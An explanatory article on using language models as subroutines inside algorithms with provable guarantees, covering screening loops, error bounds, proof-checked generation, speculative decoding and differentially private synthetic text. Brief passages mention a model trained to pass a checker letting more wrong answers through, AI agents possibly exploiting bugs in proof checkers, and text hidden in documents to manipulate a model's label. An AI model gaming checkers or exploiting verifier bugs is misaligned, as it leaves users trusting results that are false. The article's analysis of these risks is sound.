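# Using language models as subroutines inside algorithms with provable properties

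## Language model calls, guarantees and assumptions

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and returns another piece of text. Programmers increasingly use one as a component of a larger program, in which ordinary code does the counting, sorting and record-keeping and the model handles the steps that need reading or judgment. Researchers have proved a fair amount about such programs, even though language models, unlike many ordinary algorithms, come without proofs about their results and make mistakes that are hard to foresee. The proofs rely on assumptions that range from very weak to very strong.

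A *model call* is one request to a language model together with the text the model returns. The same prompt can produce different text each time, because the software usually picks words partly at random. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (Wang, 2026) therefore treats a call as one sample from a probability distribution over responses, with each possible prompt having its own distribution. The *wrapper* is the ordinary code around the calls, which decides what to ask and what to do with the answers. A *guarantee* is a proved statement that a named property of the result holds, with a stated probability, under stated assumptions. A score of 96 percent on last month's test is a measurement, not a guarantee, and a further argument is needed to apply it to next month's documents.

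### Screening 10,000 documents

Database researchers use the term "semantic filtering" for asking a yes-or-no question, in plain language, about every document in a collection. For example, a clinician might search 10,000 medical abstracts for every one that describes a randomized trial of a cancer drug. *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki, 2026) gives a similar example.

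The clinician could paste all the abstracts into a single prompt and ask for a list of the matches. *Verbalized Algorithms* (Lall, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) describes the practical problems with this approach, using the example of a company sorting thousands of customer complaints by urgency. The text may not fit in the prompt, processing is slow, and accuracy falls as the input grows. Using a single prompt also makes it hard to prove anything about the result, because if an abstract is missing from the list, the reply doesn't show whether the model rejected it or overlooked it.

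The alternative is a loop in which the wrapper starts a fresh call for each abstract, sends the question and that one abstract, accepts only "yes" or "no" (with "no" as the default for anything else), and records the label. This is slow. Kim and colleagues put the time for a collection of this size at thousands of seconds with a large model. But several properties can be proved without assuming anything about the model's accuracy. The loop makes exactly 10,000 calls, every abstract gets exactly one label, and no invented abstract can appear in the output. Text hidden in one abstract to manipulate the model can corrupt only that abstract's label. These guarantees would hold even if the model answered at random, so they don't show whether any label is right.

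### How errors pass from step to step

Analyzing an algorithm's accuracy requires a way to relate its overall error to the errors of individual model calls. *On the Design and Analysis of LLM-Based Algorithms* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), later revised as *Designing Algorithms Empowered by Language Models* (2025), provides one by representing the program as a graph. Some nodes contain a model call, along with code that writes the prompt and code that extracts the answer from the reply. The other nodes are ordinary programs. Arrows show which outputs feed which nodes. A single prompt is a graph with one model node.

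Each output y has an error E(y), which measures how far y lies from what that node would have produced if every node had done its job exactly. The analysis then needs, for each node v with inputs x₁ to xₖ, a function f such that

E(y) ≤ f(E(x₁), …, E(xₖ)).

Applying these bounds node by node, from the inputs to the last node, gives a bound for the final answer. The hard part is finding f, which depends heavily on the task.

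When an algorithm adds up counts from a model, the error in the total is at most the sum of the errors in the individual counts. Suppose the clinician only wants to know how many abstracts match, and the wrapper splits the pile into 100 batches of 100 and asks the model for a count in each. If yᵢ is the model's count for batch i and yᵢ* is the true count, the total is off by |Σ(yᵢ − yᵢ*)|, which is at most Σ|yᵢ − yᵢ*|. If each batch is miscounted by at most 2, the total is off by at most 200. As a fraction of the pile, the error is at most the average fractional error of the batches, which here is at most 2 percent. The actual error is often smaller because overcounts and undercounts cancel. For the same reason, a correct count doesn't guarantee correct labels. If the model wrongly labels 150 abstracts "yes" and another 150 "no", the count is exactly right, but the list of matches includes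 150 abstracts that don't belong and omits 150 that do.

Merging sorted lists does not increase the largest error. Suppose model calls sort k short lists of numbers, and ordinary code merges them. Define a list's error as the largest difference, at any position, between the number there and the correct number. Chen and colleagues prove that the merged list's error is at most the *maximum* of the k separate errors, however large k is. Merging sorted lists gives the same result as sorting all their numbers together, so line up the model's numbers with the true ones, arranged so that the true ones ascend. Let ε be the largest of the k errors, so that the numbers in each pair differ by at most ε. Now sort the model's numbers by repeatedly swapping neighbors that are out of order. If a stands before b with a > b, and the true values at those places are s ≤ t, then the swap pairs b with s and a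 with t. Since b < a ≤ s + ε and b ≥ t − ε ≥ s − ε, b is within ε of s, and the same reasoning shows that a is within ε of t. Every pair therefore stays within ε after each swap, so the merged list's error is at most ε.

The theorem requires each list the model returns to be in ascending order and of the right length. The wrapper can check both conditions, but it cannot check ε. It needs to make these checks because one of the models that Chen and colleagues ran tended to drop numbers from long lists.

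The most favorable case is the *minimum*. If a model writes ten versions of a program and one of them is correct, the lowest error among the ten is zero. The wrapper can use this only if it can identify the correct version, for example by running tests. Screening has no such test. Five calls on one abstract might return four "no" and one "yes", and the wrapper cannot tell which answer is right. *Algorithmic Thinking Theory* (Bateni, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2025) studies algorithms that never see the scores of their candidate answers and can only feed earlier answers back to the model as context. In the simplest version, a call succeeds with probability p, which rises to q when the context holds at least one correct answer and no more than k answers in all. The paper's results follow from this assumed behavior.

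For many graphs nobody has a usable f. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of algorithms that rely on fallible predictions, explains that bounding the error in a chain of components requires a way to measure distance between outputs and a limit L on how much a step can magnify a difference in its input. The error entering the next step is then at most L times the error just produced, plus any error added in passing the output on. If one call summarizes an abstract and another judges the summary, it is hard to say what the distance measure or L would be. Without both, this argument gives no bound, even when each call does well on its own tests.

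Chen and colleagues found in their experiments that cutting a task into smaller pieces does not always help. If 100 of the 10,000 abstracts match and the model wrongly accepts 1 percent of the rest, the clinician's list will include 99 false matches. About half of the list will then be wrong, although 99 percent of the labels are right.

### Two older ideas

Concern about accumulating errors long predates language models. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) asked how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. Suppose a part outputs the majority of its three inputs, fails on its own with probability ε, and receives inputs that are each wrong with probability at most η. In general, its output is wrong with probability at most ε + 3η, so errors can grow with each layer. But if the three inputs should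 agree and their errors are independent, the bound drops to ε + 3η². With ε at 1 percent and η at 5 percent, the first bound is 16 percent and the second is 1.75 percent.

With repeated voting, the output approaches a coin flip unless each part fails less than one time in six. Von Neumann's full construction needed parts that fail less than 0.73 percent of the time, and each added layer roughly tripled the number of parts. A machine built this way cannot be more reliable than its last part. Von Neumann removed this limit by carrying each signal on a large bundle of lines and taking the state of nearly all the lines as the signal's value. A wrapper mostly avoids the limit because ordinary code counts the votes and almost never miscounts, but the limit still applies when a model call writes the final answer.

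Algorithms with predictions are designed to benefit from advice that may be badly wrong. *Algorithms with Predictions* (Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii, 2020) begins with the example of looking up an entry in a sorted list. Ordinary binary search halves the list at every step and needs about 20 steps for a million entries. Given a predicted position, the algorithm looks there first, then at doubling distances in the right direction until it has passed the target, and then searches the stretch in between. This takes at most about 2 log₂ η steps, where η is the distance between the predicted and the true position. For a million entries, the search takes about 6 steps if the prediction is 8 places off and about 40 if it is off by nearly the length of the list. The algorithm finds the entry however wrong the prediction is, because it checks the target against the list itself.

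An algorithm that follows good advice often has a weaker worst-case guarantee. In the ski rental problem, a skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $100, and does not know how long the season will last. Renting for 100 days and then buying never costs more than twice the best possible. With a forecast, the skier picks a number λ between 0 and 1, buys on day 100λ if the forecast is for a long season, and otherwise waits until day 100/λ. The total cost is at most 1 + λ times the best possible when the forecast is right (the *consistency* factor) and at most 1 + 1/λ times when it is arbitrarily wrong (the *robustness* factor). At λ = ½, these factors are 1.5 and 3.

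A language model can supply the forecast, and the robustness bound holds however bad its output is, provided the wrapper turns that output into a number. But both examples rely on a decent method that works without a prediction. Screening lacks one, because the clinician has no low-effort fallback for reading an abstract.

### What the proofs assume about the model

The most useful thing to ask of any guarantee here is what it requires of the model, and the answers fall into three classes.

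Some proofs assume nothing about the model's answers, so the property holds for every text the model could return. Examples are the guarantee of one label per abstract and the bound on the skier's costs. This group also includes proofs in which code checks every answer before accepting it, and many proofs of privacy. These proofs still hold if the model changes overnight. However, the property may not be the one the user cares about most. For example, nobody can write a program that checks whether an abstract describes a randomized trial.

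A second class of proof requires *a random sample of checked answers*. Suppose the loop has finished, and the clinician draws 300 of the 10,000 abstracts at random, reads them, and finds no wrong labels. If 1 percent or more of all the labels were wrong, the probability of finding none in the sample would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. So the clinician can state an error rate below 1 percent, using a procedure that misleads at most one time in twenty. This holds however the model works, and even if its errors are clustered, because all the randomness is in the clinician's draw. But the checked cases must represent the rest. For new cases, this assumption usually takes the form of *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the checked and new cases would not change their joint distribution. Exchangeability may fail for next year's abstracts or after an unannounced update to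 the model.

The third class assumes *accuracy, independence or honest play*. Lall and colleagues replace the basic comparison in classical algorithms such as sorting with a yes-or-no question to a model. The classical theorem still holds if the model's answers are accurate. Independence matters because users get one run, not the average of many. If each of 10,000 labels is wrong with probability 2 percent, the expected number of wrong labels is 200 whether or not the errors are correlated. More than 300 wrong labels is close to impossible if the errors are independent, but if they are perfectly correlated, one run in fifty gets all 10,000 wrong. Honest play matters when people or models can gain from how they answer. The proof then assumes that they follow a particular strategy, or that each picks the strategy that serves it best.

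These assumptions most need outside evidence. Wang defines a series of increasingly strong conditions on models and describes the strongest, Global Bounded Error, as a goal for the technology. Wang also warns that ten calls with the same prompt can give correlated answers, in which case repetition helps little. Zhao and colleagues looked for work proving that a particular language model meets the premise of such a theorem on all the inputs the theorem covers, and found none. They add that a guarantee must specify the model version its assumptions apply to.

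### Accuracy relative to what

In practice, every accuracy guarantee compares the output with some *reference answer*, and a label is "wrong" if it differs from that reference. According to Wang, the reference can come from a program that checks the output, a scoring rubric, another language model acting as judge, or a person. Using a model as judge is a particular problem because it may make the same mistakes as the model it grades.

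Kim and colleagues use a cascade in which a cheap model labels the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a large model. The user sets a target, such as 90 percent accuracy. They explicitly count a label as correct when it matches the large model's, which they note is the standard convention in the field, so the target measures agreement with the large model. If the cascade matches the large model on 90 percent of abstracts, and the large model matches the clinician on 95 percent, then the cascade matches the clinician on between 85 and 95 percent, and only the clinician's own labels can narrow that range.

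Changing the reference can even change the class of assumption a theorem needs. Lall and colleagues use KwickSort, a sorting method that tolerates contradictory comparisons, such as A before B, B before C and C before A. The expected number of pairs it puts in the wrong order is at most three times the lowest number any ordering could achieve. This bound holds for any answers the model gives if the reference is the model's own pairwise answers, but only as far as those answers are accurate if the reference is how urgent the complaints really are.

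Chen and colleagues' error measure is also relative to the output of the same graph with perfect nodes, so it does not count errors that arise because the graph is wrong for the job. If the clinician wants only the *first* report of each trial, a loop that shows the model one abstract at a time will fail even with a flawless model, because no single abstract contains the answer.

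## Proofs that hold for any model: checking every answer

Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A wrapper can therefore ask a model for factors, multiply them, and return them only if the product is right. *Agentic Interpretation* (Mitchell and Wang, 2026) calls this pattern generate-and-check and describes it as the dominant way of using language models to analyze and verify programs.

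Suppose the checker accepts an answer only if it has the required property. The wrapper returns only answers that the checker accepts, so every answer it returns has the property, whatever text the model produces. This guarantee is called soundness. It doesn't guarantee that the wrapper will ever return an answer.

The same pattern works when the answer is a whole program. *A Modular Foundation for Building LLM-Enabled Software* (Laurent and Platzer, 2025) gives an example in which the user supplies a precise specification. One model call proposes a program, another proposes a proof that the program meets the specification, and ordinary code checks the proof. If the check fails, the wrapper tries another proof or another program. In a fuller version, models also write tests and estimate how likely each program is to be correct. The tests and estimates guide the search, but the user receives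 only programs whose proofs pass the check.

### How many tries it takes

The chance that the wrapper finds an answer does depend on the model. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n tries fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5 percent, 14 tries give a slightly better than even chance of success, and 59 tries give a 95 percent chance. The first success takes 1/p tries on average, which is 20 in this example.

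The formula applies to one problem at a time. Retries on a single problem are independent if each call is a fresh draw from the prompt's distribution. But p varies between problems, so using its average in the formula can give the wrong result. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 10 percent of the time and the other half never. Its average success rate is 5 percent, and with p at 5 percent the formula gives a 95 percent chance of success in 59 tries. But 59 tries per problem will solve only about half of the problems.

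### Checkers that accept some wrong answers

Many checkers are inexact. For instance, a set of software tests covers only some inputs, so a faulty program can pass. Suppose 1 percent of a model's proposals are right, and the checker accepts all of those and 1 percent of the wrong ones. About half of the accepted answers are then wrong, as with the clinician's list of abstracts.

In general, if a fraction f of wrong proposals pass, the wrong share of accepted answers is

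(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f).

To bring that share down to 1 percent in the example, f would have to be about one in 10,000.

Trying again doesn't help, because the first accepted answer is wrong about half the time, however many tries it took. If a problem has no right answer, this checker will still accept a wrong one within 300 tries about 95 percent of the time. The figure for f also depends on the model. It is an average over the wrong answers one model gave, and if a model was rewarded in training for passing the checker, more of its wrong answers may pass.

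A randomized checker can support a guarantee if the bound on its error probability holds for every wrong answer, not just on average. Freivalds' algorithm checks a claimed matrix product AB = C by drawing a random vector r of zeros and ones and comparing A(Br) with Cr. Any wrong C passes with probability at most ½. Using twenty fresh draws for each proposal reduces that to less than one in a million, so even after 1,000 wrong proposals the chance of accepting any of them is below 0.1 percent.

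### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics has the strictest checkers. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Software normally does the checking because there are so many steps.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The AI-written proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. It is too long for anyone to referee by reading, but the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They gave four grounds. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Dozens of people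 had compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly Mathlib's statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

The checking was quick. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independently written checker took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and another took just over three minutes on 64. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which matters because an author who can add axioms can prove anything.

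A model's failed attempts at such a proof take time and computing power, but they cannot make Lean accept a false theorem. When Anthropic had its model Claude write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. A later arrangement produced the full proof, 13 million lines of Lean, in 11 days.

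Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applies the method to 123 open-source software libraries. These libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that run a library on many generated inputs to find crashes. Fuzz tests can't rule out failures on inputs they haven't tried. Anthropic and its partner Theorem turned the tests into formal specifications, and Claude wrote proofs that cover every input under 64 megabytes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs always exit normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked the proofs.

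The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). While writing them, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. Claude could not find proofs for some other programs, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications that remain unproved. A sound method should fail in this way, by leaving an obvious gap instead of producing a wrong proof that might be hard to notice.

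### What users still have to trust

A proof checker checks only whether a proof establishes a particular formal statement, so someone still has to read the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows the numbers to be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and no proof of it should pass. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof passes and looks like a success. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement, name it after the Riemann hypothesis, and prove that instead.

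The Riemann proof was a favorable case because the statement is short and Mathlib already contained it. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formalized, the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the 26 exceptional cases, called sporadic groups. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 mathematics papers in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code does not include a statement of the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

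The checker can also be wrong. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people then found several in Lean's kernel, the small component that must approve every proof, and in other checkers. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, was therefore somewhat too confident in arguing that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and is almost impossible to fool. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to.

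Lean's developers recommend running several checkers, in the hope that they don't share a bug. This is an independence assumption about the checkers, not the model. A stronger remedy is a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Breitner built one, con-leche, which was among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. Its guarantee is relative to set theory and still depends on the compiler and computer working correctly. Errors do occur in the underlying software. The blog kirancodes.me describes a memory bug in Lean's runtime, the code that supports running Lean programs. The bug affected a file-compression library written in Lean, even though its compression and decompression code had proofs.

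Even a valid proof of a correctly written statement may not give people what they wanted. The proofs about the 123 libraries rule out crashes in particular test programs but don't show that the libraries compute the right results. They also describe single-threaded programs in a model of Linux on RISC-V, one type of processor, so applying them to the same library compiled for another processor takes a further argument. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes writing specifications and choosing assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this claim, but the gaps between papers and Lean code in OpenAI's release support it.

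### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by adjusting the output of a smaller one so that the text has exactly the same probability distribution as the large model's. The method is sound in the sense that it preserves this distribution, but it doesn't test whether an answer is right.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. A large model is slow at this, but it can compute the probabilities for several positions at once if it has a guess at the tokens in between. A small *draft model* guesses those tokens for the large model, which is called the *target*.

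Let q(x) be the probability that the draft model proposes token x, and p(x) the probability that the target model gives it. The wrapper accepts x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). If it rejects x, it draws a replacement from the leftover distribution, which gives each token y a probability proportional to max(0, p(y) − q(y)).

Suppose there are two tokens, and the target model gives "yes" 70 percent and "no" 30 percent, while the draft model gives "yes" 40 percent and "no" 60 percent. The wrapper always accepts a drafted "yes", because 0.7/0.4 is more than 1. It accepts a drafted "no" with probability 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Only "yes" has any leftover probability, so every rejected "no" becomes "yes". The output is therefore "yes" with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which matches the target exactly. If the draft model always proposed "no", the wrapper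 would accept it 30 percent of the time and switch to "yes" otherwise, so the output probabilities would be the same.

The general proof follows the same steps. The wrapper drafts and accepts x with probability q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). Summing over all tokens gives a total rejection probability of 1 − Σ min(p, q). The leftover amounts max(0, p − q) equal p − min(p, q), so they also sum to 1 − Σ min(p, q). The two totals cancel, so a rejection followed by a draw of x has probability p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)). Adding the probabilities of the two ways of producing x gives p(x).

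A bad draft model affects only speed. After a rejection, the wrapper must discard the remaining drafted tokens because they follow a token that has been replaced. If the draft model proposes four tokens at a time and each has an independent 70 percent chance of acceptance, one pass of the target model yields about 2.8 tokens on average, compared with about 1.4 at 30 percent. Both figures include the replacement token or, if all four drafted tokens are accepted, one extra token from the target model.

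The proof does require q to be the distribution that the draft tokens really came from. If the software reported 40 and 60 percent in the example but the draft model always proposed "no", the output would be "yes" only half the time. As in Kim and colleagues' cascade, the guarantee is relative to another model's output, not the truth. The cascade matches its large model on a chosen share of documents, while speculative decoding matches the target model's whole distribution, including its mistakes.

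### Questions without a checker

Generate-and-check works only where someone can write the checker. Mitchell and Wang note that many important questions about programs can't be checked this way, either because a checker is too hard to design or because the evidence can't be put in formal terms. Examples include whether an outside component is safe to use and whether a newly announced vulnerability affects the installed version. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers another such case, software that violates unwritten rules for how it should behave. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

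Debate between models is one proposal for judging answers of this kind. Mitchell and Wang propose splitting the question into small claims and having a model grade the evidence for and against each one as absent, weak or strong. The wrapper never lowers a grade, and it revisits related claims only when a grade rises. Each claim has two grades, and each grade can rise at most twice, so the seven claims in their worked example allow at most 28 rises before the process stops. This limit holds for any model, but whether the grades are right depends entirely on the model's judgment.

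## Proofs that hold for any model: privacy

Suppose a hospital wants to give outside researchers a substitute for its 50,000 clinical notes. It could have a language model write a similar note for each real one, but the new notes might repeat details about real patients. Checking the new notes one at a time can't solve this, because a harmless-looking detail may identify someone to a reader who knows enough about them. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one real note can influence the output of the whole procedure. As with generate-and-check, the proof can hold for any model.

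### Differential privacy

Call two datasets neighbors if one is the other plus a single record. A randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbors D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Leaving δ aside, differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the output about whether a record was in the data. If ε is 1, someone who was 50 percent sure that a patient's note was in the data can become at most 73 percent sure. If ε is 10, the limit is 99.995 percent. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of private synthetic data, calls values below 10 reasonable and values below 1 strong, but the formal guarantee at 10 is clearly weak. δ allows for rare outputs that break the ε limit, and is usually smaller than one divided by the number of records.

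A count is the simplest example. Suppose a hospital has 41 patients with a certain disease, and would have 40 without one particular patient. Publishing the exact number reveals that patient's diagnosis to anyone who knows about the other 40, so the hospital adds random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a standard deviation of 4. If y is the published figure minus 40, that figure is e^((2y − 1)/32) times as likely under a true count of 41 as under a true count of 40. The ratio exceeds e only if the published figure is above 56.5, almost four standard deviations too high. The exact calculation gives a δ of about three in a million at ε = 1.

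Repeated releases reveal more, because a reader can average out the noise. In the simplest case, the factors e^ε multiply, so the values of ε add up. With Gaussian noise, a tighter rule applies, and T releases with noise σ reveal as much as one release with noise σ/√T. Ten releases therefore need about 3.2 times as much noise as one for the same privacy. The privacy losses do not add up if each release uses a separate group of records.

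Later processing cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. If someone applies a function g to the output, the result falls in a set R exactly when the output falls in the set S of values that g maps into R. The inequality already holds for every S, so it also holds for the result. The function g can be a language model, and the argument holds whatever that model does.

### Private Evolution

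*Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (Lin, Gopi and colleagues, 2023) introduced Private Evolution, a method for images. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to text as Aug-PE. One of the experiments in the second paper used 75,316 medical abstracts from the PubMed database as the private data.

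The wrapper first prompts the model for 8,000 medical abstracts, using no private text in the prompts. An embedding model, which is a separate program, turns every private and synthetic abstract into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. Each private abstract then gives one vote to the synthetic abstract nearest to it. The wrapper adds Gaussian noise to all 8,000 vote counts and selects the 2,000 abstracts with the highest resulting counts. It makes three variations of each selected abstract by blanking out half of the text and prompting the model to fill in the gaps. The selected abstracts and their variations make up the next 8,000 candidates. After ten rounds, the last set of selected abstracts is the synthetic dataset.

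The privacy proof starts from the fact that removing one private abstract lowers one count by 1 in each round and leaves the others unchanged. The noise is spread equally in all directions, so the calculation for 8,000 counts is the same as for one. Choosing the winners and calling the model happen after the noise is added, so they cause no further privacy loss. For ε = 1, Xie and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 13.26 in each of the ten rounds. By the square-root rule, this is equivalent to a single release with noise of about 4.2, close to the figure in the hospital's count.

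This proof doesn't depend on the quality of the model's writing. If the model returned the same sentence 8,000 times, each private abstract would still contribute one vote per round, so the privacy guarantee would be just as strong even though the dataset would be useless.

Xie and colleagues measured how useful the synthetic abstracts were by training a small model on them and testing how often it correctly predicted the next word of real abstracts. At ε = 1, its accuracy was 24.3 percent with abstracts from GPT-2, an early language model, and 30.1 percent with abstracts from the stronger GPT-3.5. Training on the real abstracts without privacy protection raised accuracy to 43.5 percent.

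The private data added very little in the GPT-3.5 run, where the abstracts written before any voting already gave 29.7 percent. One likely reason is that each candidate received about nine votes on average, which is less than the noise. The votes helped more on reviews of machine-learning papers, where the task was to predict a paper's research area. Accuracy there rose from 34.4 to 41.9 percent at ε = 1. Training on all the real reviews without privacy gave 65.1 percent.

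The main alternative is private fine-tuning, which trains the generating model on the private texts. The training code limits each record's effect on every update and adds noise. With GPT-2 on PubMed, private fine-tuning scored higher than Aug-PE, 27.2 percent to 24.3 percent. But it requires access to the model's weights, which many companies do not provide. It also requires much more computing. For 100,000 synthetic business reviews from a larger version of GPT-2, private fine-tuning took about 1,770 GPU hours, while Aug-PE took between 27 and 139.

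### When the model doesn't write anything similar

Voting can only select from what the model has written. *MAPLE* (Chien, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the first batch consists of pizza reviews but the private reviews are about Chinese and Japanese restaurants. Rephrasing a pizza review many times is unlikely to turn it into a sushi review, and each extra round uses more of the privacy budget.

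Proofs of usefulness therefore need assumptions about the model. In *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering*, McMillan, Talwar and Zhou (2026) assume "reachability", which means that when the model varies the synthetic text nearest to a private one, enough of the variation must point toward the private text. They measure error as the average distance the synthetic texts would have to move in the embedding space to match the private ones. With n private records, this error shrinks roughly in proportion to (1/(εn))^(1/k), where k is the dimension of the space that the model's variations fill. Without a helpful model, the exponent depends on the length of the embedding lists. For lists of 128 numbers, halving the error could take about 2¹²⁸ times as many records. They measured an effective dimension of about 15 for common text generators. Even if k is that low, halving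 the error takes about 33,000 times as many records, so the bound is much better but still weak.

McMillan and colleagues also prove that the usual ways of picking winners can miss a constant fraction of the groups in the data, even when the groups are clearly separate. The hospital's synthetic notes could omit a rare disease even though the privacy guarantee held for every note. Their own version takes distances into account when picking winners. Under the reachability assumption and some others, it provably covers every group above a minimum size, which grows with the square root of the number of records. On real text, it was competitive with the older versions and covered more of the data in several settings.

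MAPLE aims to improve the poor first batch. A language model fills in a table with one row per private text, choosing each attribute's value from a fixed list. An existing differentially private method then produces a synthetic version of the table, using a tenth of the privacy budget. Each prompt for the first batch contains one synthetic row and ten examples drawn from 50 texts that people have donated without privacy protection. MAPLE then runs a few rounds of Aug-PE.

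Chien and colleagues tested this on 29,000 biology abstracts. They scored the output with MAUVE, which measures how similar two collections of text are, with 1 the best score. At ε = 1, MAPLE scored 0.68, while Aug-PE with donated examples but no table scored 0.49. MAPLE also used two rounds where plain Aug-PE used eight, which by the square-root rule roughly halves the noise in each round, even after setting aside some of the privacy budget for the table. The results come from single runs, and the donated texts came from the same collection as the private ones, so a hospital whose donated texts are less like its private ones might see a smaller gain.

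Text that looks like the private data may still lack the information that made the data valuable. In *ContinuousBench*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) argue that older tests hide this problem because current models can nearly solve them without any training. They built two collections of about 200,000 texts each, one about invented creatures and one of recent news, and wrote questions that a model could not answer from its earlier training. Each tested fact appeared in roughly 200 texts or more, so protecting individual records did not require hiding the fact. The table gives the percentage of questions that a small model (one billion parameters) answered correctly.

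| What the model trained on | Creatures | News |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 1.0 | 9.6 |
| The real texts | 88.2 | 51.3 |
| Synthetic texts without privacy | 86.3 | 53.0 |
| Synthetic texts from private fine-tuning, ε = 100 | 6.9 | 13.7 |
| Synthetic texts from Private Evolution, ε = 10 | 0.2 | 9.2 |

The model learned nothing about the creatures from Private Evolution, which makes sense because the generator had never encountered them and voting could not supply their names. Private fine-tuning did little better, even at an ε so large that it guarantees almost no privacy. With a model four times as large, private fine-tuning at ε = 10 lowered the MAUVE score for the creature texts only from 0.83 to 0.73, but accuracy fell from 92.5 to 3.9 percent, so the synthetic texts kept the style without the facts. MAPLE's table probably wouldn't fix this, because its fixed options can describe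 a text's topic but can't include a name that nobody listed in advance.

### Private prediction

In private prediction, the model reads the private records, and the wrapper makes the choice of each token private. *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2024) divides the records into batches of, for example, 250. Each record in a batch goes into its own prompt, with an instruction to generate similar text. At every step, the model scores each possible next token under each of the 250 prompts. The wrapper clips the scores to between −c and c, averages them across the batch, draws one token, and adds it to all 250 prompts.

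Language models normally draw tokens by the softmax rule, which gives a token with score z a probability proportional to e^(z/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. The exponential mechanism, a standard tool in differential privacy, has the same form. It picks an option with score u with probability proportional to e^(εu/2Δ), where Δ is the most that one record can change any score. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the two rules coincide when τ = 2Δ/ε. Ordinary sampling is therefore already private if the scores are bounded and the temperature is high enough.

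Removing one record changes each token's average score z by at most Δ, so it changes the term e^(z/τ) by a factor of at most e^(Δ/τ). A token's probability is its term divided by the sum of all the terms, and that sum also changes by at most a factor of e^(Δ/τ). The probability therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(2Δ/τ), which is e^ε. Clipping keeps Δ at or below c divided by the batch size, whatever scores the model gives, so this guarantee also holds for any model.

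Amin and colleagues got good text with c = 10, a batch size of 250 and a temperature of 2. These settings give Δ = 0.04 and an ε of 0.04 per token. Privacy loss grows with each token, and by their theorem, with δ at one in a million, a batch can produce about 87 tokens before its total ε reaches 1 and about 6,800 before it reaches 10. Batches contain different records, so the losses don't accumulate across batches. The hospital's 50,000 notes would make 200 batches and yield about 17,000 tokens at ε = 1, enough for perhaps a hundred short notes.

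The wrapper also runs the model on a prompt with no private text. When a noisy test shows that this prompt's predictions are close to the batch's, the wrapper draws the token from that prompt, which uses none of the privacy budget. This helps most with rigid formats, where a model can guess the punctuation and field names. For movie records in a structured format at ε = 1, it raised the share of well-formed records from 81 to as much as 96 percent and produced about nine times as many.

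The synthetic examples were useful for simple tasks. An older GPT-3 model sorted news stories into four topics with 25 percent accuracy with no examples, 79 percent with 64 synthetic examples at ε = 1, and 85 percent with 64 real ones.

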